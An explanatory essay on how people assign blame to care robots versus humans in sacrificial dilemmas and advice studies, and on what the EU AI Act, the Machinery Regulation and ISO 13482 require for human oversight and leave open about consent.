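When an outcome is bad, people look for someone to blame, and they may judge a robot by different standards than they would a person. The best-known experiments on this use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by letting another die.

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked 316 people about a human or a robot that could save four people by sacrificing one. Participants expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected the human to, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. In a 2016 follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and colleagues found the same pattern, but when participants saw a picture of the robot, the pattern appeared only if the robot looked mechanical. Participants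 judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person, which matters for care because many care robots have faces.

A robot can attract blame even when it only gives advice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) reports these average blame ratings for advisers:

| Recommendation | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Don't act | 3.39 | 5.26 |

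The experiment provides very strong evidence that people blame robots more than humans for advising inaction, but the evidence is inconclusive for advising action. It is also inconclusive on whether people blame a robot adviser differently for advising inaction than for advising action, so the experiment only partly replicates the earlier finding that people blame robots more for inaction than for action.

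In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), however, participants mostly blamed a robot somewhat less than a human or a company for the same conduct. They also blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it didn't, but tended to blame humans more when the outcome was worse. The experiment varied what the agent knew and whether harm followed, not whether the agent acted or held back, so it doesn't contradict the other studies, but it does show that people don't always blame robots more.

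### How far sacrificial dilemmas apply to care

The Finnish experiments suggest that a care robot should hold back when it is in doubt, since participants judged a robot more harshly than a human nurse for forcing medicine on a patient. In the dilemma experiments, people blamed the robot for holding back, but there intervening meant harming one person to save others, whereas the Finnish robot used force for the patient's own sake.

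That second kind of case is much more common in care, where an assistive robot will seldom have to sacrifice one resident for four but will often deal with somebody who says no. Participants in the dilemmas also know in advance that four people will die if nobody acts. When a robot detects a thud, the outcome is uncertain, and most of its alarms may be false. The participants are also strangers reading a short story, whereas a daughter whose mother lay on the floor all night may blame the robot for reasons unrelated to how many people it could have saved.

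The dilemmas are most relevant where help really is scarce, such as when one nurse must respond to two falls or two patients need the same ventilator. Even there, people's responses to the dilemmas predict how onlookers will react but don't establish what the robot should do. A hospital that chose its triage rule to minimise blame might protect itself at the patients' expense.

Blame can also fall wrongly on someone who had little power to prevent a machine's failure. Such a person is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* discusses Jeremy Banner, who died when his Tesla drove under a semi-trailer. The driver of a car on autopilot may have no time to react to a sudden emergency, yet the carmaker may insist that the driver is always responsible.

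If a robot gives a night nurse ten seconds to approve its choice between two residents, her "yes" records that a human decided, but she has had no chance to check anything. People in an emergency may also follow a robot they have just seen fail. It would be fairer to hold each person responsible for what they controlled: the manufacturer for a sensor that missed a fall, the manager for the ranking the robot used and for having one nurse on duty, and the nurse for what she did once she understood the situation.

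### What European law and the safety standard require

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems most closely. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

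The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and deciding which emergency calls get help first. As adopted in 2024, the Act can also classify AI as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that EU law requires an independent body to check. Many robots that only give reminders and converse would probably fall outside both groups. The Act exempts triage systems made purely for military use.

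Article 14 does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots with powered moving parts and requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the dangers their machines create. A machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Where relevant, it must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. For a robot by a hob, that would favour announcing an action before taking it.

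ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition, still current in June 2026, treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard that designers must control. By then a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage. It covers service robots in homes and businesses, but not industrial or medical ones, and includes requirements for physical contact between people and robots. Genorma's catalogue entry for the European version, *prEN ISO 13482*, lists the Machinery Regulation as related law. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers often use them to show that they have met legal requirements.

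### What the rules leave open about consent

All three sets of rules mainly protect people from harm that a machine causes, and give much less guidance about harm that a robot could prevent. For instance, a stop button does not help a man who is choking.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. A robot that asks first and one that acts unless stopped could both comply. The article also doesn't settle who should oversee a robot in a private home. The Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care home would therefore have to appoint a trained overseer for a high-risk robot, but a daughter who sets one up in her mother's home would not. If the daughter can override the robot but her mother can't, the robot is under human oversight, yet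 the mother may have no say in what it does.

The rules also don't determine when a robot may act against a refusal. Whether it may keep a confused man indoors depends mostly on national law about mental capacity and restraint, which lawmakers wrote with human carers in mind. EU data-protection law is a little more specific about calling for help. It allows someone to share health information to protect a person's life when that person is physically or legally unable to consent. This covers a woman unconscious on the bathroom floor, but not the woman with the sore hip who has clearly refused an ambulance. A robot that reports her injury anyway would need another legal basis, such as earlier consent that she hasn't withdrawn.
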